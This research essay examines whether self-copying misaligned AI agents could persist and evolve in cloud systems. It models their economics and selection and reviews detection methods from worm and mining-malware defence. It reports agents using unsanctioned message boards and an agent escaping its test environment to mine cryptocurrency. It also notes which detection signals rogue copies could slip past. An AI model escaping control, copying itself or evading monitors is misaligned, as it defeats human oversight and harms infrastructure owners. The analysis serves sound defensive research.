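Anderson suggests that selection might act on whole groups of agents, because any process that removes groups will favour the most persistent. As support, Anderson notes that OpenAI erased an early message board without detecting it and that agents later established another. The dates in METR's account point to a different explanation. OpenAI replaced the software store on 6 July, which erased the messages. On 8 July, agents in newly launched tests set up two boards about five hours apart. The agent that set up the second, which became the main board, did not know about the first. The old messages were gone, but the new agents had similar training and were in a similar situation, which is enough to explain why the behaviour came back without any group having survived.

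Success could shape later agents if a developer trains its next model on records of agents that did well, because the new weights may carry some of their behaviour. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so training may have strengthened the habit. Anderson expects reports of the incident to enter future training data too, but without a large effect. In both cases the developer chooses, so the process would be closer to breeding than to natural selection, even if nobody intended the result.

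To show selection among the agents themselves, researchers would have to observe agents starting new agents from their own files, and find that inherited differences in those files affect how many they start. An experiment could compare two sets of runs, each lasting many rounds. In the first, the winner of each conflict would supply the notes for all three agents in the next. In the second, the notes would come from one of the three chosen at random. If readiness to use force rose consistently in the first set but not in the second, winning would be selecting for it.

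A similar test could apply to the habits on the message board, which can spread between agents even when the agents do not reproduce. The first mailbox had "mailbox" in its name, and the second, which was created independently, had "inbox". The agent that METR caught copying had just looked at a mailbox with "inbox" in its name and used the same word, so such names can help trace which version an agent copied. Selection among habits would require one version to spread faster because of how it differed from the other. The two mailboxes worked in almost the same way, and the first probably failed because few agents had a reason to write to its owner.

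## Could misaligned self-copying agents persist in a cloud?

For natural selection to turn misaligned agents into a lasting and growing problem in a cloud, five things would have to be true:

1. Agents can obtain computing resources without their operators' approval.
2. On average, each copy makes more than one successor before someone removes it.
3. Copies inherit differences.
4. Those differences affect how long copies last or how often they copy themselves.
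5. The traits that spread conflict with human interests.

Agents that could obtain resources and replace lost copies might persist without selection. The other conditions determine whether they would also change, and whether those changes would be harmful.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a similar list for assessing AI systems. They would check whether a system can start new instances, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in later versions, how those can vary, what selects among them, and what access the system has to tools such as browsers and cloud accounts. The list doesn't include rates of copying or removal, so a system could have all five properties and still die out.

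### Obtaining computing resources

There is good evidence that agents can obtain small amounts of computing. The models that Black and colleagues tested in 2025 could rent cloud machines, although they struggled with identity checks. Agents may also have a motive, because more computing could help them do what they are trained to do. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses METR's May 2026 study of AI companies, explains that developers train agents to be very aggressive about solving problems, or at least about convincing people that they have solved them.

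In a 2026 article in *AI and Ethics*, Ulrich argues that cloud platforms, open-source software and cryptocurrency already provide the conditions for software to evolve. Ulrich develops this argument through three fictional scenarios, including one about chatbot companions that seek resources. The scenarios illustrate how agents might build up computing budgets, but they are not evidence that any agents have done so.

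An agent can obtain a machine more easily than it can keep one. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR concluded that agents inside AI companies could start a small unauthorised deployment in early 2026, but that the deployment would probably fail if people actively investigated. That finding may not apply to a public cloud, where the provider has less reason to suspect any particular customer. But an agent there would have to find money to rent machines, whereas an agent inside a company uses computers the company has already paid for.

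### What a copy has to earn

Renting one H200 graphics processor for two days cost about $100 to $200 in October 2026. A copy that pays for its own H200 must earn $50 to $100 a day to keep running. It must earn more than that to multiply, because a new copy needs money before it has any income.

Suppose the parent pays a new copy's rent for its first two days. (Hintze needed about two days to train one imperfect copy of a small language model. Copying the weights directly is faster, but the new copy would still have to find paid work.) Let $e$ be a copy's daily income, $c$ its daily rent and $d$ its daily removal rate once it is earning. The copy has $e-c$ left over each day, lasts $1/d$ days on average and pays $2c$ for each successor, so its reproduction number is

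$$R=\frac{e-c}{2cd}$$

Setting $R=1$ gives the break-even income:

$$e=c\,(1+2d)$$

| Average life of an earning copy | Break-even daily income if rent is $50 | Break-even daily income if rent is $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 days | $52.50 | $105 |
| 10 days | $60 | $120 |
| 5 days | $70 | $140 |
| 2 days | $100 | $200 |
| 1 day | $150 | $300 |

Rent is most of the expense for copies that last ten days or more. When copies last only two days, replacing them costs as much as running them.

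These figures assume that copies pool their money. If each copy's savings are lost when it disappears, a copy needs a surplus about 44% larger, because many copies will disappear before they can afford a successor. With a rent of $50 and an average life of ten days, the break-even income rises from $60 to about $64.

The rent also depends on the model's size. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least eight, and renting eight costs $400 to $800 a day. Several agents can share one running model and divide the rent, but they all stop if someone switches it off.

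A copy that uses a machine without permission pays no rent. It can multiply if it spreads to new machines faster than their owners remove it. Mirai's copies could not do this without their operators' help.

Whether any current agent could break even is unknown, because none of the replication tests measured income.

### What shortens a copy's life

Suppose a copy earns $90 a day and pays $75 a day in rent. It saves $15 a day, enough to cover the $150 cost of a successor every ten days, so its copying rate is 0.10 per day.

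Removal rates from independent causes add. If crashes alone would end a copy after an average of 50 days, and the cloud provider closes accounts after an average of 30 days, the combined removal rate is $1/50+1/30$, or about 0.053 per day. A copy then lasts about 19 days on average and has an $R$ of about 1.9, so the lineage can grow.

If defenders also search the cloud once a week and find and remove half of the copies each time, the effect over a week is equivalent to an extra removal rate of $\ln 2/7$, or about 0.099 per day. The total removal rate rises to 0.152 per day and the average life falls to about 6.6 days. $R$ falls to about 0.66, so the lineage shrinks even though each search misses half of the copies.

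Spending limits remove copies sooner when more of them share an account. With a $1,000 limit, one copy costing $75 a day can run for about 13 days, but ten copies can run for about 1.3 days.

Closing an account removes every copy that depends on it at once. If a lineage's 100 copies all depend on one account, and accounts last 30 days on average, the lineage has about a one in 30 chance each day of losing them all. $R$ is an average, so it doesn't reflect this risk.

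### The case that a population could last

METR's 2024 threat model of rogue replication describes how a population of agents might become established. A model leaves its developer's control, and agents running it earn money, pay for computing and start more agents. METR found no decisive barrier to the population growing to the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers, and thought it might be hard to shut down.

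Agents of roughly human ability could be hard to eliminate, even if governments made a concerted effort, while still being unable to take over or do great damage.

The break-even example suggests that thousands of agents are much more plausible than millions. If each copy needs its own H200 and $90 a day, 3,000 copies would have to earn about $100 million a year, and a million copies about $33 billion. Sharing processors would lower these figures, but each copy would probably also earn less as the population grew, since copies of one model have the same skills and would compete for the same work.

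Governments and manufacturers might also respond to the first such population by tracking advanced processors more closely, which could make new chips harder for the agents to get. The agents' share of the world's computing might then shrink even if they kept the machines they had.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who wrote *The Selfish Machine* with Friederich, doubts that misaligned self-copying agents would cause a catastrophe. He calls worms and viruses a natural experiment, running since the 1980s with billions of machines to attack, and notes that they have not taken over the internet. Self-copying AI would likewise face a security industry that keeps improving its defences.

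That record is good evidence against a takeover but weaker evidence against persistence. The Hajime botnet, for example, was still running more than four years after its last update. In the 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry also considers it plausible that someone will eventually release self-replicating AI, by accident or on purpose, and expects that it would be very hard to eradicate. This view of persistence is close to METR's.

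The malware record provides even less evidence about adaptation, because programmers made nearly all the useful changes. AI agents might be able to make such changes themselves.

### Which differences copies inherit

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems easily meet the inheritance requirement for natural selection, because later versions only have to resemble earlier ones. One of his examples is Chrome, which Google's engineers improve version by version. By this definition, nearly all software development involves inheritance. But Chrome would stop improving if its engineers stopped working on it, so a lineage that adapts without human help needs agents that pass on differences themselves.

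Agents can pass revisions to their copies through their instructions, memory and tool code. Rana and Singh cite a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. If the agent then copied its current files, the new agents would start with those revisions.

The objection from Hintze's experiments is that selection may favour agents that stop changing. Boudry and Friederich object instead that AI developers borrow improvements from one another. The more traits pass between unrelated lineages, the less each lineage's success depends on what it inherited. But borrowing does not prevent adaptation. Bacteria often exchange genes with unrelated bacteria and still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

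Hendrycks supports the argument with the Price equation, which separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect inheritance:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is a trait, $w$ is the number of copies an agent leaves, and $\Delta z$ is the average difference in $z$ between an agent's copies and the agent. A bar or E means an average over the population. The covariance, Cov, is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies.

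Suppose half of a group of agents are frugal and leave an average of 1.2 copies each, while the others leave 0.8. Let $z$ be 1 for a frugal agent and 0 for any other. The first term is then 0.10, so with perfect inheritance the frugal share rises from 50% to 60% in one generation. If a quarter of the frugal agents' copies lose the trait, the second term is −0.15 and the frugal share falls to 45%. The trait becomes rarer even though it helps agents replicate, just as useful notes are lost when agents rewrite them. Resemblance between versions is therefore not enough for a helpful trait to spread.

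### Clean-up as a source of selection

Hendrycks compares two AIs, one that is easy to deactivate and another so integrated into daily operations that deactivating it is inconvenient. People are more likely to deactivate the first, so the second is more likely to last. But many differences between agents will have no effect on survival, and luck may matter more than the differences that do. For example, if a provider closes accounts for reasons unrelated to what the agents do, the survivors will be no better at lasting than the agents they outlived.

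Deliberate clean-up is less random, so it may select for agents that evade it. In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI systems able to undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be absolute.

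The warning about escape is sound, but control doesn't have to be perfect to eliminate a population. It has to push $R$ below 1 and keep it there until the last copy is gone. The danger is that a resistant variant appears before then.

Suppose defenders reduce $R$ to 0.8 in a population of 1,000. Each generation is then 80% of the size of the last, so before dying out the population makes about

$$1{,}000\times\frac{0.8}{1-0.8}=4{,}000$$

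more copies. Suppose also that one copy in 100,000 acquires a change that raises its $R$ to 2, which gives it an even chance of founding a lasting lineage. The chance that the population survives is only about 2%. But if agents that rewrite their own files produce such a change once in 1,000 copies, the chance is about 86%.

Stronger clean-up helps in both cases. If defenders reduce $R$ to 0.2, the population makes only about 250 more copies, and even with one useful change per 1,000 copies, its chance of survival is about 12%. If clean-up barely keeps the population shrinking, the population makes many more copies and so has far more chances to adapt.

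### Hendrycks's case for selfish agents

Hendrycks argues that selection will generally favour selfish agents, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread, often at others' expense. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the less constrained agent will sometimes do better. Competing companies and armies would then adopt it. Some developers might build safer agents, but these would be outcompeted.

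Hendrycks sees an early sign of this in the decline of chess programs like IBM's Deep Blue, which followed rules people could inspect. Systems that learn for themselves have replaced these programs because they perform better, although their makers understand them less well.

The paper's idea of selfishness is very broad, however. An AI that puts people out of work counts as selfish even if it has no concept of a human being. Selection could therefore favour agents that are selfish in this sense without favouring agents that would resist removal.

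Boudry and Friederich accept that commercial AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that it will therefore become selfish. Dogs also meet these conditions, but people often kill a dog that attacks someone or prevent it from breeding. Companies, customers and regulators mostly want AI that is obedient and useful, so an AI that showed signs of wanting power would usually be at a disadvantage.

Domestication in this sense does not guarantee safety, because some breeders want fighting dogs and an army might want lethal AI. But in those cases the danger would come from the aims of the breeder or the army.

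Competition does not always erode safety either. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors because it has many more uses, and so more ways to fail.

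Hendrycks anticipates the point about breeding and replies that people rarely select freely. A company may prefer a cautious agent but choose a reckless one because its rivals have. If so, the distinction between artificial and natural selection would make little practical difference. This competitive pressure is a good reason to expect some bad choices, but the two processes still differ, because a company that can withdraw a bad product cannot simply withdraw a lineage that copies itself on other people's machines.

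There is largely no dispute about that kind of lineage. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AI systems could pose a grave danger if they competed and reproduced without human supervision. They object to the claim that today's market already works that way.

### Is AI too clever to domesticate?

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool without making the animals harder to control, but AI developers select for intelligence, which might make AI systems harder to control.

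Boudry replies that developers have selected chess computers for skill for decades, and that the machines now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it has no opportunity to escape control. The OpenAI agents that set up an unsanctioned message board had general abilities and access to real software, so they are a better guide to how agents in a cloud might behave. Those agents got around their controls, though apparently to pass their tests. People had launched every one of them.

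A second disagreement concerns models that anyone can download. Müller and colleagues say that when hobbyists, platforms and criminals all copy and modify agents, the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that most domestication worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners each chose which animals to breed for their own reasons, and their varied preferences produced many kinds of dog instead of one. This fairly describes agents that people copy. But once agents copy themselves, they are all under the same selection pressure to replace the copies they lose, whatever their first owners wanted.

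In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) pointed out in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responded the same month in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing anything about genetics.

Unlike a dog, an agent can have a very large number of identical copies, so even a rare failure can happen many times. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, a thousand tests have about a 90% chance of missing it, but copies that perform ten million tasks will do it about a thousand times.

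Boudry's essay also argues that today's language models do not really deceive anyone in their own interest, because a deployed model's future does not depend on whether the deception works. This may hold for a model that a company runs and replaces, but it would not hold for an agent that copies itself, since successful deception could determine how many successors it leaves.

### What a cloud would favour

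Even without supervision, agents would start out shaped by their training, as feral animals are by domestication. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated animals and plants return to the wild, notes that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive there, although many have managed it. A commenter on *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* wrote that feral dogs keep much of what people bred into them and are still more likely to lick a person than to bite. Agents trained to ask permission and obey instructions might be similarly bad at operating independently, and exact copies of their weights would preserve that training.

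Selection would favor different changes depending on what limits the copies. In the earlier example, where rent is $75 a day and a copy earns $90, earning 10% more raises a copy's $R$ by 60%, while lasting 10% longer raises it by only 10%. If copies earned $750 a day, either improvement would raise $R$ by about 10%. Selection would therefore favor higher earnings much more strongly than avoiding removal when agents are close to breaking even.

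Selection among agents that pay rent for their machines could be fairly harmless if the money came from satisfied customers, who would select agents much as breeders do, but it would be harmful if fraud earned more. Copies that used machines without permission would have no rent to pay and no customers to satisfy. Selection would favour whatever helped them reach new machines and stay on them, which would bring them into direct conflict with the machines' owners.

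A population of self-copying agents could cause harm without becoming more hostile. In its account of *Evolvable AI*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argues that an efficient replicator would eventually divert resources that people need, because both depend on the same supply. In a cloud, quotas and prices would limit this for a time, and the first effects would probably be higher bills and slower machines.

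Boudry expects a long contest between self-copying AIs and their pursuers that neither side wins for good, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The analogy is imperfect because a parasite that kills its hosts too quickly runs out of places to live, while these agents would live on computers. Harming people would reduce the agents' numbers only if it also stopped the computers or the agents' income. Boudry acknowledges that our ancestors wiped out several species of large animals, but thinks feral AIs would be in a different position because they would face capable AIs on the human side.

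### Three routes to persistence

Agents could last in a cloud because one of them plans well, because the most durable of many different agents survive, or because a lineage improves over many generations. These routes require different parts of the five-part argument:

| Condition | Planning by one capable agent | Sorting among many agents | Cumulative adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can obtain resources | Required | Required | Required |
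| Copies make more than one successor | Enough to replace losses | Required for at least one variant | Required for many generations |
| Copies inherit differences | Not required | Required | Required, with useful new differences arising |
| Differences affect survival or copying | Not required | Required | Required |
| Favoured traits conflict with human interests | Not required if the agent is already misaligned | Only for sorting to make the population more harmful | Only for adaptation to make the population more harmful |

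An agent that plans could persist by noticing when a copy disappeared and replacing it. This could work even if all the copies were identical, so evidence that agents do not evolve would not count against it. The agent would need a reason to keep itself going, and the usual explanation is that survival is useful for almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a published version of Boudry's essay, objects that this argument depends on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation. Self-preservation could evolve even if those assumptions were false, because agents that happened to preserve themselves would become more common whatever their goals.

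Sorting can succeed even if the average agent fails. Suppose people start 10,000 agents with different instructions, and ten of them have an $R$ of 1.5 while all the others are below 1. Each of the ten has a one in three chance of founding a lasting lineage, so the chance that at least one does is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10}\approx 98\%$$

A test of a few typical agents would probably miss all ten survivors. These might be the agents that use the fewest computing resources, and they would not have to be clever or hostile.

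Cumulative adaptation is the most demanding route, because the population has to survive long enough for useful changes to arise and spread. Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. That may be possible for programs that cost almost nothing to copy. But if a copy needs ten days to save enough money for a successor, there would be about 36 generations a year, or roughly 2,900 in 80 years. Hintze's population became accurate copiers in only 16 generations, but at this rate that would take more than five months, and defenders would be learning too. However, agents can also revise their files between copyings, so useful changes could build up faster than they would through copying alone.

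An agent that plans well could prevent this kind of adaptation. Boudry and Friederich expect that advanced AI systems that escaped human control would direct their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. An agent that wanted its successors to share its goals would have reason to check each copy and discard any that had changed.

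## Detecting self-copying agents and telling spread from evolution

Any population of agents that persists leaves records of its resource use with several organisations, each of which sees only part of the activity.

### Who can see a copy

| Organisation | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The customer whose account or machines the copy uses | Bills, lists of its machines and programs, its own activity logs | Other customers' accounts |
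| The cloud provider | Processor, memory and network use across all customers | Whether a customer approved a particular program |
| The model provider | Requests to its models from each account | What the agent's machine does between requests |
| The payment firm | Who pays which provider, and how much | What the computing is for |

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts to identify the traces a runaway agent would leave. When an agent in a company's cloud account uses a model over the internet, the model provider logs each request, and the company's own systems log each use of a tool. Because the most capable models run at a few providers, one interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring traffic to them "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

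Self-copying agents are hard to detect from provider traffic because so many ordinary developers use the same providers. Heavy traffic is weak evidence by itself, and only unusual scale or timing stands out. An agent that runs its own model locally sends no requests to a provider, and outsiders may learn of it only from people who dealt with it. Bollinger and colleagues could not check any of their proposed signals against a real case because nobody has confirmed one.

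Bills are a cruder signal, but they become more useful as a lineage grows. The same study estimates that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens a day, at a cost of about $75. If a customer's daily spending normally varies by 5% around $10,000, or $500 either way, one such agent would be hard to notice. Seven would add $525, slightly more than the normal variation.

### Four ways to detect a replicator

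Detection by known pattern compares files, memory or traffic with examples analysts have already studied. It is usually precise, but somebody must first find and analyse an example.

Detection by unusual behaviour flags departures from a description of normal activity, so it can catch something new, but its record is mixed. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues about years of attempts to flag odd behaviour on servers automatically: "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written patterns had worked better.

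Resource accounting compares what is running with what someone requested. If the orchestrator is set to run 40 instances of a program and the bill covers 43, the extra three need an explanation.

The last method is to trace which process started which. An operating system can record the parent of every new process, so an investigator can follow the chain back to its origin. The chain leads to the orchestrator and its operator's settings for an autoscaled web shop, but to another agent for an unauthorised copy. If the copy is on a different machine from its parent, the investigator also needs network records to connect the chain across them. In *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring*, Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner (2026) propose keeping such records as matrices of the traffic between agents, which they tried on simulated agents surveying a virtual environment.

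Behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a program is an agent. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied how companies could find AI agents that employees run on Windows computers without approval. They describe a program $p$ by its behaviour $\beta(p)$, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, and its identity $\iota(p)$, such as the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if

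$$\beta(a)=\beta(b)\quad\text{and}\quad\iota(a)\neq\iota(b)$$

A detector that uses only $\beta$ can't distinguish between two processes with the same $\beta$. If one is an agent and the other an ordinary script, the detector will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the script.

Canale and Soulis tested this with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads. One behavioural rule flagged any script-running program that held an encrypted web connection and had started a command shell, and another applied the same test to all programs. Both rules flagged every harmless twin. Their own detector, which also checked whether the remote service was a known AI provider, flagged none of the twins and caught every agent in most runs. It caught an intermittently active agent in about one scan in three, so if scans are hourly and independent, finding such an agent would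 take about three hours on average.

Self-copying agents are especially hard to distinguish from authorised services that use the same model and provider. A detector can tell the two apart only by checking a record of what people have approved, so keeping that record up to date may help more than developing better behavioural tests.

### From immune systems to worm detectors

Security researchers have worked on similar problems for decades. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994) compared protecting a computer to the immune system's task of telling the body's own cells from foreign ones. According to Somayaji's *Learning from the Immune System*, their work was the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to computers.

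Their method divides a protected file into short strings, which it treats as "self". It then generates random strings and discards any that match self, much as the body destroys immune cells that react to its own proteins. The remaining strings become detectors. If one of them later matches part of the file, the file has changed.

Two strings match if they agree in enough adjacent positions. If a random pair matches with probability $P$, then $N$ detectors all miss a random change with probability

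$$(1-P)^N$$

In one set-up $P$ was about 0.05, so 46 detectors should miss about 9% of changes. Real viruses were easier to find because they change more of a file. When the researchers infected a standard program with a virus called Timid, two detectors noticed the change in 73% of trials and ten noticed it in all 100.

Forrest and colleagues also wanted each computer to have its own set of detectors. In a hard test, where only one instruction in a program had changed, a set of 50 detectors detected the change 38% of the time. If five computers with separate sets are checked for the same change, the chance that at least one detects it is $1-0.62^5$, or about 91%.

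The method suits files that should stay the same, such as an agent's weights. Its memory files are expected to change, so a detector that reported every change to them would raise alarms constantly.

Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002) proposed looking at connections instead of files. A fast worm tries to reach as many different machines as possible, while an ordinary computer mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently. Twycross and Williamson's *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (2003) turned this into a working program. The program keeps a list of five recent contacts and lets connections to them through at once. Connections to other machines wait in a queue, which releases about one a second. If the queue reaches 100, the program blocks all further connections. It stopped the Nimda worm in a quarter of a second. Because it delays connections before it blocks any,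 a mistake usually means only a short wait for the user.

*Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) describes EarlyBird, a system that detected the copying itself. It ran for eight months on part of a university network in San Diego. Most worms of the time sent much the same code to every victim, so EarlyBird looked for content that kept recurring and had travelled from at least 30 sources to at least 30 destinations. It then produced a pattern that other systems could use to block the worm.

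EarlyBird detected every worm outbreak that public security mailing lists reported while it was running. It detected one of these worms, Kibvu.B, even though the worm made only 37 infection attempts in the 40 minutes after EarlyBird first recorded it. EarlyBird took up to five seconds to detect Slammer, less than the worm's doubling time of 8.5 seconds. A threshold of two sources and two destinations cut detection time to one second, but the system then reported about 100 times as many suspicious strings, most of them probably harmless.

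Most of EarlyBird's false alarms came from junk mail and from standard text at the start of e-mails and web requests. Singh and colleagues could exclude the standard text automatically. Popular files on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, were harder to distinguish from worms because many users pass pieces of the same file to many others, which produces the same traffic pattern.

Speed mattered because worms could spread faster than people could respond. Singh and colleagues cite simulations in which defenders had about an hour to identify a worm like Code Red, but perhaps only 60 seconds for one like Slammer. AI replicators have been much slower in tests, taking from half an hour to several days per copy. At that pace, defenders would have more time to combine several sources of evidence before acting.

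### How clouds detect mining malware

Of the threats cloud providers routinely deal with, cryptocurrency-mining malware is the closest to an unwanted replicator. In 2022, when Google introduced a service to detect it, a Google executive told VentureBeat that mining had been very hard to spot unless customers built monitoring into their own applications.

Google now examines the memory of customers' virtual machines for signs of cryptocurrency mining. Google Cloud's *Execution* page describes a test that compares fingerprints of running programs with those of known mining software. *Cryptomining detection best practices* describes another that searches for patterns such as the fixed numbers used in mining calculations. Google tells customers to investigate either finding immediately because miners can run up large bills.

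Google Cloud also checks whether the core of a virtual machine's operating system has changed while the machine is running. This is close to what Forrest and colleagues had in mind, since that code should normally stay the same.

These tests would help against an agent that mines cryptocurrency to pay for itself. Such an agent is plausible. Live Science reports that in December 2025 researchers linked to Alibaba described an experimental agent that had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

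An agent that earns money in ways other than mining would be harder to recognise. Mining software has to perform a particular calculation that few other programs have a reason to perform. Self-copying agents have no equivalent calculation and can run on the same models and tools as thousands of legitimate services, so finding a popular open model in a virtual machine's memory does not show that the machine is running a self-copying agent.

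A fingerprint would be much more informative for weights that no customer should have. A single match to a company's unreleased model in a stranger's cloud account would justify an investigation. Exact copying prevents the weights from adapting, and it would also make every copy match the fingerprint.

### Does moving a model give it away?

The security experts who told Live Science that moving a large model would look suspicious had a particular test in mind. In the Palisade study, as Live Science reports, each agent had to copy a file of about 119 gigabytes. At one gigabit a second, transfers would take about this long:

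| What the agent copies | Size | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| A model with 500 billion weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours |
| The weights in the Palisade test | 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes |
| The small model on Saxton's home computer | 768 megabytes | 6 seconds |
| An agent's text files and notes | 1 megabyte | Less than a hundredth of a second |

Whether a 119-gigabyte transfer stands out depends on the network. If an office computer normally sends two gigabytes a day, the transfer equals about two months of its traffic, and even a simple alarm should detect it. In a data centre where customers move models every day, a file of that size may be ordinary, so to flag it the provider would need to know that the machine had no reason to receive a model.

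The argument is weaker for small models. A file of 768 megabytes is less than half a day's traffic for the same office computer, and software updates can be larger. So far, the limited ability of small models has partly offset the difficulty of detecting their transfers. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that models running on consumer hardware were "really not that smart". But if small models improve as quickly as Zhou and Freeman forecast, defenders cannot rely on large transfers as a warning for much longer.

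Agents that consist of text files transfer even less data when they copy themselves, but most of them rely on a model that somebody else runs. Each copy of such an agent sends a steady stream of requests that the model provider can count. The provider's account records are therefore a better place to look for these agents than network traffic between machines.

### Why rare replicators produce mostly false alarms

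Even a very accurate test gives mostly wrong alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a cloud runs 1,000,000 workloads, of which 10 are unauthorised replicators. A test detects 99% of replicators and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else:

$$10\times0.99\approx10\ \text{real}\qquad 999{,}990\times0.001\approx1{,}000\ \text{false}$$

The test flags about 1,010 workloads, of which only about 10, or 1%, are replicators. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take an analyst 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour days. A provider that ran the test daily would need more than 20 analysts for this threat alone.

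Suppose the provider then applies a second, independent test that is just as accurate to those 1,010 workloads. It again detects 99% of the replicators but flags only about one of the 1,000 harmless workloads. That leaves about 11 workloads, 10 of them replicators, so the share of alarms that are real rises from 1% to 91%.

This improvement depends heavily on the two tests being independent, meaning that harmless workloads that set off one are no more likely than other harmless workloads to set off the other. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 false alarms come from unusual but legitimate services that copy large files and start many instances, and that these set off both tests. The second test then leaves about 111 workloads, of which only 9% are replicators.

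Tests that rely on the same evidence are especially likely to fail together. Google Cloud's *Use Virtual Machine Threat Detection* notes that one program can set off both of its mining tests, since both examine memory. Google combines such findings into one if they come from the same source on the same day. A check of memory and a check of payment records would probably be more independent, though a large, legitimate but badly documented AI project could still trigger both.

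The replicators may all be copies of one agent, in which case a test will tend to catch all of them or none. A detection rate of 99% across many kinds of agent may therefore mean that the test usually finds a whole lineage and occasionally misses one entirely. The similarity between copies also helps defenders, because an investigator who has confirmed one copy can look for its relatives by searching for similar files and accounts.

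Measuring a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1% takes a lot of data. The bench that Canale and Soulis used has nine harmless workloads, which give 45 results if each runs five times. Even if none of 45 independent runs produced a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, or 60,000 false alarms per million workloads. Canale and Soulis say that their bench is too small to rank detectors.

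### Telling evolution from spread

A growing number of copies shows only that a lineage is spreading. Evolution is a change in the share of copies that carry an inherited trait. To show that selection caused the change, an investigator needs to know which copies descended from which, how common each inherited trait was over time, and how much the shares would have changed by chance alone.

Digital evolution platforms typically record ancestry as a simulation runs, according to *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution* (2025). An equivalent record for agents would give each copy an identifier and list its parent, its start and end times, and fingerprints of its weights, instructions, memory and tool code.

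*Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (2024) warns that lost data and the overhead of collecting everything in one place make perfect records inefficient or even impossible in very large systems. Records of agents spread over several clouds would also be split among companies. Investigators would then have to reconstruct part of the family tree from similarities between files, as researchers did with Mirai's password lists. The tree's shape can contain evidence of selection, but as the paper's title indicates, ecology and spatial structure also affect it. A tree in which a few ancestors have most of the descendants is therefore not enough to show selection.

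The best-developed method for separating adaptation from luck began with *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (Bedau and Packard, 1992), which simulated "bugs" that searched for food. Each bug inherited a table of 1,024 entries that determined how it moved in each situation. New entries arose by mutation, but many were useless, and an entry could survive for a long time because its bug never needed it. Bedau and Packard therefore counted how often bugs used each new entry. Moving used energy, so an entry that bugs kept using over many generations probably helped them find enough food to make up for the energy they spent.

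Bedau and Brown (1999), in *Visualizing Evolutionary Activity of Genotypes*, applied the idea to self-copying programs that competed for space, in a world similar to Tierra but without parasites. They measured the activity of program type $i$ by adding up its share of the population, $c_i$, from its first appearance to time $t$:

$$a_i(t)=\int_0^t c_i(\tau)\,d\tau$$

A type that makes up 20% of the population for 50 days reaches an activity of 10, while one that makes up 1% for five days reaches 0.05.

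These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, because some types become common by chance. Bedau and Brown therefore ran a neutral version of the same world, with the same rates of reproduction and mutation. Which program reproduced was random, so no type could have an advantage. Leaving aside the original ancestor, the highest activity in the real run was about 1,000 times the highest in the neutral one, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

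*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) uses similar measurements to classify evolving systems by whether their adaptive activity is absent, limited or unlimited. It places the fossil record in the unlimited group, but not Echo, a simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate. This classification offers a way to distinguish sorting among existing variants from cumulative adaptation. Sorting would produce a burst of activity that ended once the best existing variant had won, whereas in a population that kept adapting, new variants would continue to rise above the neutral baseline.

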